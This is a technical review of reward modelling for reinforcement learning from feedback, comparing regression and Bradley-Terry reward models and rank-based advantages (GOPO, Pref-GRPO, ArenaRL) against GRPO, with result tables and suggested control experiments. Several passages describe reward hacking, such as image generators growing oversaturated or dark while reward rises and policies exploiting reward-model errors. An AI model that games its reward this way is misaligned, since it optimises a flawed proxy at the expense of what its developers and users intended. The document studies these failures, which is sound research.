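The paper links to a public code repository, which should allow others to check the loss functions and the scaling of the scores. A page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *LLM judge reward model*, offers a reward model that loads with this code. It was posted by thomasbllx, apparently the first author's account. The model's file name suggests that it was trained by regression with random seed 42, and a second page from the same account offers one for seed 7. Both models are based on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is newer and larger than the paper's models, so the group seems to have tried regression on it too. Neither page lists results, and the models don't resolve the conflicts in the paper.

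A few more PPO runs would reveal much more about the cause. The simplest test is to multiply the regression rewards by about 9.5, to match the ListNet rewards' reported standard deviation, and change nothing else. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.1 to about 0.01 would test nearly the same thing, but it would not shrink errors in PPO's value function relative to the rewards, as multiplying the rewards would. If the policy then learned as well as it did with ListNet, the scale of the scores would have been the problem. If it still failed, the order of the scores or the size of their errors would be the more likely cause.

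An equally useful reverse test would divide the ListNet rewards by 9.5, which would keep their order but make their spread as narrow as regression's. If score compression caused regression to fail, PPO should also fail on these rewards at the original settings. If PPO still converged in about 1,000 steps, narrow scores could not explain why regression failed.

A third comparison would standardise the rewards from every model, since developers can do this easily. The paper calls its advantage "normalized", but the formula subtracts the value function's prediction without dividing by a standard deviation. If the code does divide by one, the spread of the scores mattered less to the PPO updates than the paper suggests.

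It would also help to train the regression baseline properly, by trying several learning rates and checking that the model at least separates the templates. Regression should be able to reach a separation ratio near 0.93 on this data, and comparing that model with ListNet would show whether the ranking loss still has an advantage. Each run would need to be repeated with several random seeds, and raters who don't know which reward model trained the policy would need to mark the explanations. With one unexplained mark per method, we can't tell whether the difference between 2.9 and 3.2 is larger than chance.

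## Other comparisons of regression and preference rewards

The regression model of Bailleux and colleagues barely distinguished a sound explanation from a remark about penguins. With human ratings and larger language models, regression matched Bradley-Terry training in one study and beat it by a wide margin in another. But both studies mainly compare reward model accuracy, and experiments that also train policies usually change more than the loss.

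### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected HelpSteer2-Preference in 2024 so that regression and preference training could be compared. Annotators compared two answers to each prompt and rated each answer on five qualities, including helpfulness. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the ratings with squared error and on the preferences with Bradley-Terry losses. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better answer should get the higher score.

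| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry on pairs made from the ratings | 92.9 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, then regression | 92.2 |

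The best versions of the two approaches scored 93.0 and 92.7 on RewardBench, which is too close to show which is better. Each score has a sampling error of about half a point, and the researchers chose the best of up to four checkpoints using the same benchmark. They conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in them. The result for plain Bradley-Terry, which ignores the strength of each preference, fits this conclusion, but the margin loss uses the strength and did no better than plain Bradley-Terry.

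Training on ratings first and preferences second gave the best result of the main methods. The extra accuracy seems to come from the new judgements, not from the change of loss. When the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage, the score stayed at about the level of regression alone. The reverse order did worse than regression alone, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch in scale. Bradley-Terry scores ran from about −35 to 5 and the ratings from 0 to 4, so regression started with very large errors.

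The two approaches used the same pool of answers. Regression trained for two passes on about 20,000 rated answers, while Bradley-Terry trained for one pass on the 6,766 pairs left after filtering. A second pass made the Bradley-Terry models overfit.

### Forty smaller models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, using the same ratings and preferences with 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. Regression did better for 37 of the 40, by 13 points on average. The table groups their results by model size.

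| Parameters | Models | Regression | Plain Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | 12 | 66.2 | 61.0 |
| 3 to 6 billion | 7 | 77.6 | 60.7 |
| Over 6 billion | 21 | 80.4 | 64.1 |

Ahrabian and colleagues' scores give little support to their claim that the gap is much smaller for stronger models and might close at 70 billion parameters, which would agree with Nvidia's result. The gap is smallest among the smallest models, where neither loss works well. Their two examples of strong models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, have gaps of 10 and 16 points, and Falcon3-10B, the third-best regression model, has the widest gap, at 28 points.

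The Bradley-Terry models seem to have learned very little. Their average accuracy was 63%, and guessing would give 50%. In RewardBench's Chat category, which pairs a good answer with a bad one, Falcon3-10B chose the good answer 96% of the time after regression training and 53% after Bradley-Terry training.

The loss alone is unlikely to explain such poor results. Ahrabian and colleagues got 55.6% from Bradley-Terry with Llama 3.2 1B and 69.9% with Gemma 2 2B. Liu, Pan and colleagues had reached 76.7% and 82.4% with Bradley-Terry models of the same families and sizes, using simulated binary labels. Ahrabian and colleagues' regression models, at 67.8% and 78.0%, also did worse than Liu, Pan and colleagues' Bradley-Terry models.

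Unequal training is a more likely cause. With batches of 64, the Bradley-Terry model gets about 105 updates from one pass over the preference pairs, 20 of them at a reduced learning rate, while the regression model gets about 600 from two passes over the rated answers. The regression model was also trained on five ratings per answer, and the researchers chose the weights for combining its five outputs by testing them on preference pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss did not use the strength of each preference.

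Ahrabian and colleagues observed much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry than with regression. This is the opposite of the pattern Bailleux and colleagues report, although it concerns training the reward model rather than a policy. Regression seems easier to train on this amount of data, which is useful to a developer with a few thousand rated answers and a small model.

### From accuracy to policy training

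For their main PPO experiment with HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used the combined reward model after extrapolating the parameter changes from the second stage, which raised its RewardBench score to 94.1. They also ran PPO with an older regression reward model trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings. Both runs started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The benchmarks in the table use versions of GPT-4 as the judge.

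| Policy | MT Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| PPO on regression rewards | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 | 1,506 |
| PPO on combined rewards | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |

PPO with regression rewards clearly changed the policy and improved its MT Bench score almost as much as PPO with the combined rewards. However, the researchers used MT Bench to choose checkpoints, so AlpacaEval 2 and Arena Hard are better evidence. Regression rewards brought no gain on AlpacaEval 2 and a loss on Arena Hard. The shorter answers may have contributed to that loss, because language models that act as judges tend to favour long answers and only the AlpacaEval 2 scores here are corrected for length.

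The reward models differed in their base models and training labels as well as their loss. The regression model used the older Llama 3 as its base and scored 88.8 on RewardBench, over five points lower than the combined model. Another experiment suggests that the labels matter. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. With the same DPO loss and settings, the policy scored 52.8 on Arena Hard when trained on the preference annotations and 47.7 when trained on pairs made from the ratings. Part of the advantage of the combined rewards may therefore come from how annotators gave their judgements.

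PPO was also unstable with the preference-based rewards, so Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every two steps and kept those from steps 26 and 40 of two successive rounds. With the same reward model, REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline reached 85.0 on Arena Hard, compared with 58.6 for PPO. They suspect that PPO's value function introduced bias and instability. In these experiments, the choice of optimiser mattered more than the choice between the two reward models.

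Nvidia's next data set, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has no matching ratings. It contains more than 40,000 preference comparisons, including ones on science, programming and 13 languages other than English. The researchers chose the scaled Bradley-Terry loss because it had beaten the plain and margin versions in 2024. Their main experiments did not test it against regression again, so the choice is evidence only about Bradley-Terry variants.

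The policy results from this data set suggest that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model. The team used the leave-one-out method to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on three reward models, including the combined model from 2024. The team preferred RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two newer tests of reward-model accuracy, because the top models already scored close to the maximum on RewardBench.

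| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy's Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual data | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| English data | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| Combined model from 2024 | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |

Before training, the policy scored 62.4 on Arena Hard. The multilingual reward model was almost 12 points more accurate than the 2024 model on RM-Bench, yet the policy trained with it scored 11 points lower on Arena Hard. Each policy was trained on prompts from its reward model's data, so differences between the prompts may explain some of the lower score. Even so, a 13-point lead in accuracy like the one Ahrabian and colleagues found for regression does not guarantee a better policy.

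### Predicting a distribution over quality levels

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, try to combine the fixed level of regression scores with training on comparisons. Their model predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 9.

The method needs no new output layer. A language model reads the prompt and one answer, and the method takes the probabilities it assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as its next word and rescales them to sum to 1. If $p_c(k)$ and $p_r(k)$ are the probabilities of rating $k$ for the preferred and the rejected answer, the probability that the preferred answer gets the higher rating is

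$$P=\sum_{k=1}^{9}p_c(k)\sum_{j<k}p_r(j)$$

and the loss is $-\log P$. Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a 7 or an 8 with equal probability, and the rejected answer a 6 or a 7. The preferred answer then gets the higher rating with probability 0.75, and the two tie with probability 0.25. The reward is the average rating, here 7.5 for one and 6.5 for the other. Choosing the most probable rating instead lowered accuracy by 9 to 18 points, which the researchers attribute to ties.

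This loss doesn't fix the level of the scores by itself. It reaches zero once the two sets of possible ratings no longer overlap, so ratings of 2 and 1 fit a unanimous preference as well as 9 and 1. The scale only limits the gap to 8, whereas a Bradley-Terry gap has no limit. What the language model has already learned about ratings probably helps set the level, because even without quality labels, scores were generally above 5 for good answers and below 5 for bad ones.

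To set the level more firmly, Chen and colleagues add labels of good, normal or bad and tie them to ratings of 7 to 9, 4 to 6 and 1 to 3. The first version of their loss only rewarded placing both answers in the right ranges, so when the two labels differed, it did not favour a 9 over a 7 for the better answer. The final version extends the rewarded combinations of ratings so that the loss again favours wider gaps. It can also train on a mix of labelled pairs and pairs that have only a preference.

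The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on about 130,000 samples. With the same 32-billion-parameter model, the new loss without quality labels beat Bradley-Terry by 1.1 to 2.1 points on four benchmarks. Adding the quality labels raised accuracy on questions with verifiable answers by 1.1 to 2.1 points across four model sizes but lowered RewardBench scores at every size. Chen and colleagues suspect errors in the labels. An AI annotator produced most of the labels, with simple manual corrections.

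The quality labels improved results on every measure when the role-playing answers had more careful manual labels. The table gives the average of four measures for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Role-play data only | With general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Rating distribution | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Rating distribution with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

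Without the quality labels, the rating distribution is only slightly better than Bradley-Terry with a margin, so most of its advantage over that method comes from the extra information the labels give about quality level.

The labels also reduced expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right, from 10.6% to 5.2%. In a test on 100 good and 100 bad answers, the labels moved most scores into the 7-to-9 and 1-to-3 ranges.

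These scores, like regression scores, suit filtering by a fixed threshold. They may be less suitable for training a policy that already writes good answers, because its rewards could all fall between 7 and 9, with little variance. The main experiments don't test this. They measure how well the model ranks and selects answers, but don't train a policy or include a matched regression model.

### Regression and ranking rewards for robots

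Researchers have trained policies for simulated robots on both kinds of reward. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. A network assigns a reward to each moment of a demonstration, and a Bradley-Terry loss compares the demonstrations' total rewards. A policy trained on the learned reward with reinforcement learning can perform better than any of the demonstrations. D-REX, from the same year, creates the ranking automatically. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the policy's actions and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour.

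Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, replaced D-REX's ranking with regression. D-REX ranks behaviour with less noise above behaviour with more, but does not measure how quickly performance falls as noise increases. Their method, SSRR, first estimates a reward from the demonstrations and uses it to score behaviour at many noise levels. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the relation between noise and performance, and trains a new reward network so that the total reward matches the curve.

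In the reported results, SSRR's learned rewards had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true rewards, compared with about 0.75 for earlier work, and its policies did about 90% better. SSRR also starts from a different imitation method and an initial reward estimate, so the loss may not account for all of the gain. But regression on a smooth curve clearly gave rewards that a policy could learn from, and the curve included the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which a ranking would have discarded.

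*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) made a broader comparison of reward models and policies across six types of simulated feedback, including ratings and comparisons, in ten environments. It found that feedback other than comparisons can also produce strong reward models. The simulated ratings come from the environment's true reward, so this is weaker evidence about human raters, who may use the scale inconsistently.

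### Where regression holds up

Regression did well when its targets were averages and the researchers tuned its training. Several people rated each HelpSteer2 answer, and the final rating was the average after removing outliers. SSRR's curve smooths out the noise in individual attempts. Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each loss, and Ahrabian and colleagues did so for each model. Bailleux and colleagues used the same settings throughout. Tuning is probably the more important difference, because a well-fitted regression model could have separated the quality tiers even with Bailleux and colleagues' random labels.

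Tuning the learning rate was not enough for Bradley-Terry in the 40-model study, which used few updates. Bradley-Terry's failure on easy pairs resembles regression's failure on the penguin explanations. A reward model that can't separate an obviously good answer from an obviously bad one has a training problem, and its results are a poor basis for comparing losses. Developers can check for this problem with a few dozen easy pairs before policy training.

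The two PPO experiments with regression rewards also used very different KL penalties. Wang and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1 and chose 0.005 for their regression run, while Bailleux and colleagues used 0.1. The same difference in reward could therefore move Wang and colleagues' policy much further from its starting point.

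## Using ranks instead of scores in the policy update

A ranking loss uses the order of answers to train a reward model. Developers can also use the order later, when they turn rewards into advantages. The optimiser then uses only each answer's rank in its group, not how far apart the scores are. This works with any reward model, including one trained by regression. Two reward models that rank the answers in the same order give the policy the same update, so score compression alone can't weaken that update.

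Researchers developed these methods for GRPO. When scores fall in a narrow range, PPO's updates shrink but GRPO's stay full-sized, which is a problem if the scores differ only by chance.

### How GRPO magnifies noise

GRPO scales the advantages in every group to a variance of 1, even when the scores differ only because of random errors. If a policy generates eight equally good answers, the update should ideally leave it unchanged, but the highest-scoring answer gets an advantage of about 1.6 on average, whether the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.0002.

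More generally, let $\sigma_q^2$ be the variance that real differences in quality add to a group's scores, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance that errors add. The share of the advantages' variance that comes from errors is then

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

This share rises as the policy's answers become more alike. With $\sigma_e=0.02$, it is 4% when $\sigma_q$ is 0.1 and 50% when $\sigma_q$ is 0.02.

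Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this problem an "illusory advantage". They work on image generators, whose reward models often give nearly equal scores to similar images. They derive a gradient whose size is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. However, the derivation holds the differences between rewards fixed as $\sigma_r$ shrinks, when the differences shrink too. Narrow scores increase the share of error in each GRPO advantage, not the overall size of the advantages.

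*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors of a language model that judged solutions to open-ended tasks. For one example query, scores varied about as much when the judge scored the same solution repeatedly as they did across a group of solutions. The variation across the group already includes the judge's random error, so real differences between solutions account for less of it than this comparison suggests. For example, if the error's standard deviation is 80% of the group's, errors account for 64% of the variance and real differences for only 36%.

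A single query can't show how common this is. The measurement also applies only to judges that generate text with some randomness. A conventional reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so its mistakes are repeatable.

A reward model's consistent errors don't average out over many prompts. If the model gives slightly higher scores to darker images, the darkest image in a group of otherwise equal ones always gets the largest advantage, and the policy's images gradually darken. The darkest image would still come first if the same scores were converted to ranks.

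### Three ways to turn ranks into advantages

The simplest method is group ordinal policy optimisation, which Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, introduced as a replacement for GRPO's advantages. The reward model scores each of the $G$ answers as usual. The answer in place $\rho_i$ then gets the advantage

$$A_i = 2-\frac{4(\rho_i-1)}{G-1}$$

The best answer gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. With eight answers, neighbouring values are 0.57 apart. Choi and colleagues argue that reward models trained on comparisons are better at ordering answers than at measuring the gaps between them.

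Pref-GRPO also replaces the reward model, using a judge that compares every pair of images in the group and picks the better one each time. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. GRPO then standardises the win rates as usual. If the judge is consistent, the win rates of eight images are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the advantages run from −1.53 to 1.53.

Comparing every pair is expensive for long answers, so ArenaRL uses a knockout tournament:

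1. The policy writes one solution by always choosing the most probable next word. This solution serves as the anchor. The policy writes the other $N-1$ solutions with random sampling.
2. The judge compares each sampled solution with the anchor, and the results give every solution a provisional rank, or seed.
3. The tournament pairs the highest seed with the lowest, and so on, so that good solutions don't eliminate each other early. The winner of each match advances.
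4. Solutions that survive longer rank higher. Average scores from earlier matches separate those that go out in the same round.
5. The ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0, which GRPO's formula standardises.

The judge compares each pair in both orders, because language models may favour whichever answer comes first. Seeding and the tournament each take $N-1$ comparisons, so the total grows in proportion to the size of the group.

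| Method | Judgements for 8 answers | Judgements for 16 answers | Best advantage among 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOPO | 8 scores | 16 scores | 2.00 |
| Pref-GRPO | 28 comparisons | 120 comparisons | 1.53 |
| ArenaRL | 14 comparisons | 30 comparisons | 1.53 |

Ranks also change what the policy learns to maximise. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer outscores another random answer from the policy. On average, $(G-1)(1-p)$ of the other answers rank above it, so its expected advantage in GOPO is

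$$2-4(1-p)=4p-2$$

The policy therefore learns to outscore its own typical answers as often as possible, regardless of the margin. A style that scores slightly higher than those answers 60% of the time and much lower the other 40% becomes more likely, even though it lowers the average reward.

### Pref-GRPO and image generation

Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. The baselines used standard GRPO with scores from existing reward models, including HPSv2 and UnifiedReward. Pref-GRPO used a related pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think. UniGenBench, the team's own benchmark, has 600 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image contains what the prompt describes. GenEval is an older benchmark that also tests how well images match their prompts.

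| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 |

The fourth row is the most useful because it changes only the step from scores to advantages. Wang and colleagues took the UnifiedReward scores, counted how many other images each image outscored, and trained on the resulting win rates. This raised the UniGenBench score by 0.7 points, and switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.1. Ranks therefore account for about an eighth of the total gain on UniGenBench and about a quarter on GenEval. Without repeated training runs, the 0.7-point gain could be due to chance.

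Ranks may have had a larger effect on how the images changed during training. With HPSv2 scores, the reward kept rising while the images became heavily oversaturated from around step 160. With UnifiedReward scores, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. Converting the UnifiedReward scores to win rates substantially reduced the darkening, and Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the main stabilising factor. However, they base this on example images and did not measure brightness or count the spoiled images.

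A larger spread of rewards can't explain the improvement, although Wang and colleagues list it as an advantage of win rates. Pref-GRPO divides the win rates by their standard deviation, which removes any difference in overall spread. Ranks do limit the effect of outliers. With eight images, one unusually high score can get an advantage of up to $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, in GRPO, but only 1.53 after conversion to ranks. If a few very dark images had scores far above the rest, this limit would slow the drift.

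The image-quality measurements don't clearly show the reward hacking either. A policy that had over-optimised UnifiedReward should score highest on it, but the policy trained on UnifiedReward scores got 3.14 and Pref-GRPO got 3.26. Both did better than the starting model on three quality measures not used in training.

Random mistakes by the judge reduced Pref-GRPO's performance only slightly. Reversing each comparison with a probability of 10% lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.5 to 67.9. A small drop makes sense because such errors pull every expected win rate towards one half by the same proportion, and standardising the win rates restores the original scale.

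### ArenaRL and ArenaFlow on long tasks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, to plan journeys, write research reports and do other writing tasks. Travel planning and research involve many steps, including web searches and calls to map or ticket services. They first fine-tuned the model on example solutions. Qwen3-Max was the judge for both ArenaRL and the GRPO baseline. It scored one final answer at a time for GRPO, while for ArenaRL it compared two solutions, including their reasoning and calls to outside services.

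*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to ArenaRL, also tested Pref-GRPO on the travel and research tasks, using a judge that compared only final answers. In the table, the travel and research results are win rates against solutions from strong commercial models, and the writing results are average scores from language-model judges. The percentages in brackets are the shares of research tasks that ended in a valid answer.

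| Training | Travel | Research | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 16.4 | 16.7 (32%) | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 16.4 | 25.2 (17%) | 73.6 |
| Pref-GRPO | 32.2 | 47.3 (96%) | – |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 (99%) | 80.3 |

GRPO did not improve results on the travel tasks and improved them only slightly on writing. On research tasks, it nearly halved the share of valid answers, and its win rate of 25.2% is based on only 17 answers. ArenaRL improved results on all three tasks by wide margins. Qwen3-Max was also one of the two judges for the travel and research tests, and those tests used comparisons, as ArenaRL's training did. This may favour ArenaRL, though language-model judgements agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time.

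These results don't show how much ranks contributed, because the judge's task changed too. Moving from GRPO to Pref-GRPO introduces ranks but also switches the judge from scoring answers to comparing them. ArenaRL then lets the judge read the whole solution.

A test with groups of two better separates the effect of ranks from other effects. Unless the two answers' scores are equal, GRPO's standardised advantages are always 1 and −1, the same as with ranks. ArenaRL still reached a win rate of 20.8% on travel planning with groups of two, compared with 16.4% for GRPO. Ranks can't explain this gain, so it probably comes from the judge's comparisons or its access to the full solution. With groups of 8 and 16, ArenaRL reached 32.5% and 41.8%.

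A fairer baseline would also give GRPO more judging. ArenaFlow reports 128 judge calls for GRPO and 240 for ArenaRL, which also uses about five times as many tokens. With a similar number of tokens, the GRPO judge could score each answer five times. Averaging those scores would cut the variance of its random errors to a fifth without using ranks. Neither comparison includes this baseline.

The choice of tournament seems to matter less than the number of comparisons it saves. With groups of eight, comparing every pair gave a travel win rate of 32.9%, and the seeded knockout gave 32.5% with half as many comparisons. A double-elimination tournament with random pairings gave 30.2%. With 250 test queries, the sampling error is about three points, so the benefit of seeding is uncertain. Comparing solutions only with the anchor gave 27.8%, probably because this gives little information about how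 the other solutions compare with each other.

ArenaFlow keeps the tournament and also has the judge mark the steps that helped the winning solution most, with more weight for matches in later rounds. If a solution has a positive advantage, its marked steps get up to twice that advantage. The judge also writes short descriptions of successful strategies, which ArenaFlow stores and adds to later prompts if they have proved useful.

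Without the initial fine-tuning, ArenaRL had a travel win rate of 35.9% and ArenaFlow had 55.4%. Removing the stored strategies reduced ArenaFlow's win rate to 41.2%, and removing the extra credit for important steps reduced it to 48.6%. Most of the improvement over ArenaRL therefore seems to come from reusing stored strategies in the prompt, which has little to do with how ranks are converted into advantages.

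### GOPO with an unchanged reward model

Comparing GOPO with GRPO gives the cleanest test of ranks because both methods use the same reward model. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise posts and to chat, using eight answers per prompt. GPT-5 compared answers from the GOPO and GRPO policies after the same number of training steps. The table averages GOPO's reported win rates over three sampling temperatures, which control how random the answers are.

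| Policy | Task | Average over training | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Summaries | 55% | 56% |
| 1.7 billion | Chat | 51% | 52% |
| 4 billion | Summaries | 53% | 51% |
| 4 billion | Chat | 53% | 54% |
| 8 billion | Summaries | 57% | 56% |
| 8 billion | Chat | 53% | 57% |

The differences are small but mostly favour GOPO. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the steps. At that point, its answers were about as good as the final GRPO policy's, with win rates of 50% to 53%. In a third task, following precise instructions, the 1.7-billion-parameter policy reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints with GOPO. Programs checked those answers, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

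GOPO's speed may come partly from its larger advantages. Their mean square is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

compared with 1 for GRPO. With eight answers this is 1.71, and Choi and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient's random part grows by the same factor. The useful part of the gradient grows as well, so multiplying the advantages doesn't make the update more or less reliable. But it makes the reward about 1.3 times as strong relative to the KL penalty, and with plain gradient steps it also acts like a higher learning rate.

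GOPO's KL divergence rose faster than GRPO's. The researchers stopped training the larger models when the GOPO policy had drifted from its starting point as far as the smallest model did in 500 steps. The GRPO policy had drifted less by that step, so it may have done worse only because it was at an earlier stage of learning. On summaries from the 4-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 56% of comparisons over the first 40% of training but only 50% over the last three checkpoints, which fits this explanation. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.3, or comparing the policies at equal KL divergence, would test it.

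If the scores of eight answers follow a normal distribution, their ranks have an average correlation of about 0.95 with the scores, so using ranks changes the shape of the advantages only slightly. Ranks can make a large difference only when the scores are skewed or contain outliers, as may happen with real reward models.

Choi and colleagues also claim that GOPO is more robust with large groups. They prove a constant limit on the size of its gradient, while the limit they prove for GRPO grows slowly with the number of answers. But GRPO's gradient also has a constant limit. GRPO's advantages have a mean square of 1, so their mean absolute value can't exceed 1. Under the same assumptions, this gives a limit half as large as the one they prove for GOPO.

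### What ranks discard and what they invent

Suppose one answer in a group of eight scores 1 and the other seven score close to 0. GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. GOPO gives the good answer 2, but three of the poor answers also get positive advantages, the highest of them 1.43. If the order among the poor answers is random, their advantages cancel out over many groups and only add noise. If the order reflects a slight bias towards long answers, the policy learns to write longer ones.

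Ranks also discard a Bradley-Terry model's estimate of how certain each comparison is. For responses in neighbouring ranks, GOPO treats a score gap of 0.1, where either response is almost equally likely to be preferred, the same as a gap of 3, where the higher-scoring response is close to certain to be preferred.

Ranks also do not solve the problem of equally good answers. GOPO spreads eight equal answers from 2 to −2, which is wider than GRPO's advantages for the same scores. In Pref-GRPO, the raw win rates vary less when the judge is uncertain. Their standard deviation is typically about 0.19 if the judge chooses at random, compared with 0.33 if it orders all eight images consistently. But dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference. Subtracting the mean without dividing would give uncertain groups smaller updates.

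A similar correction works with ordinary scores. GRPO implementations often add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Raising this constant to 0.02, about the size of the scoring error in the earlier example, would halve the advantages in a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, but reduce them by only 7% in a group with a standard deviation of 0.28. The right constant depends on the reward model, and these experiments did not test its effect on training.

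### Comparisons that keep the size of the gap

A policy update can compare answers without reducing the results to ranks. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use a model that gives each pair of answers graded scores on three dimensions learned from preference data. For each dimension, they average an answer's scores against the rest of its group and standardise the result. They then sum the three resulting advantages, using weights that depend on the prompt.

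Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, this method achieved a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2. GRPO achieved 41.9% with a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size, trained on the same preference data. A large improvement over GRPO is therefore possible without ranks. The gain has several possible causes, because the new method also monitors whether one dimension has begun to dominate and adjusts the weights and the KL penalty.

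The averaging step alone would change nothing with an ordinary reward model. Averaging the differences between one answer's score and the other scores gives

$$\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}(r_i-r_j)=\frac{G}{G-1}(r_i-\bar r)$$

which is the same as GRPO's advantage after standardising. Comparisons add information only if the judge can notice something when it sees two answers together that it misses when it scores them separately.

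### Evidence on stability

Most of these experiments measure the quality of the final policy. ArenaRL reports only final results for its comparison with GRPO. Its only training curve rises steadily to 71% on one travel task, with no GRPO curve for comparison. GRPO's unchanged travel result suggests that training stalled. The drop in valid research answers is better evidence of harm, although it doesn't show when during training the harm occurred.

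Pref-GRPO's reward curves and example images follow training and show the reward rising while the images get worse. GOPO's reward curves and repeated win rates also cover all of training, but they mainly measure speed. GOPO's KL divergence rises faster, which is a reason for caution because a policy that moves further from its starting point has more opportunity to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

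Choi and colleagues resampled answers with several random seeds, but this doesn't show how much the result would vary if they trained the policy again. A direct test of stability would be to train several policies on identical scores, half with GRPO's standard advantages and half with ranks scaled to the same variance, and count how many runs fail.
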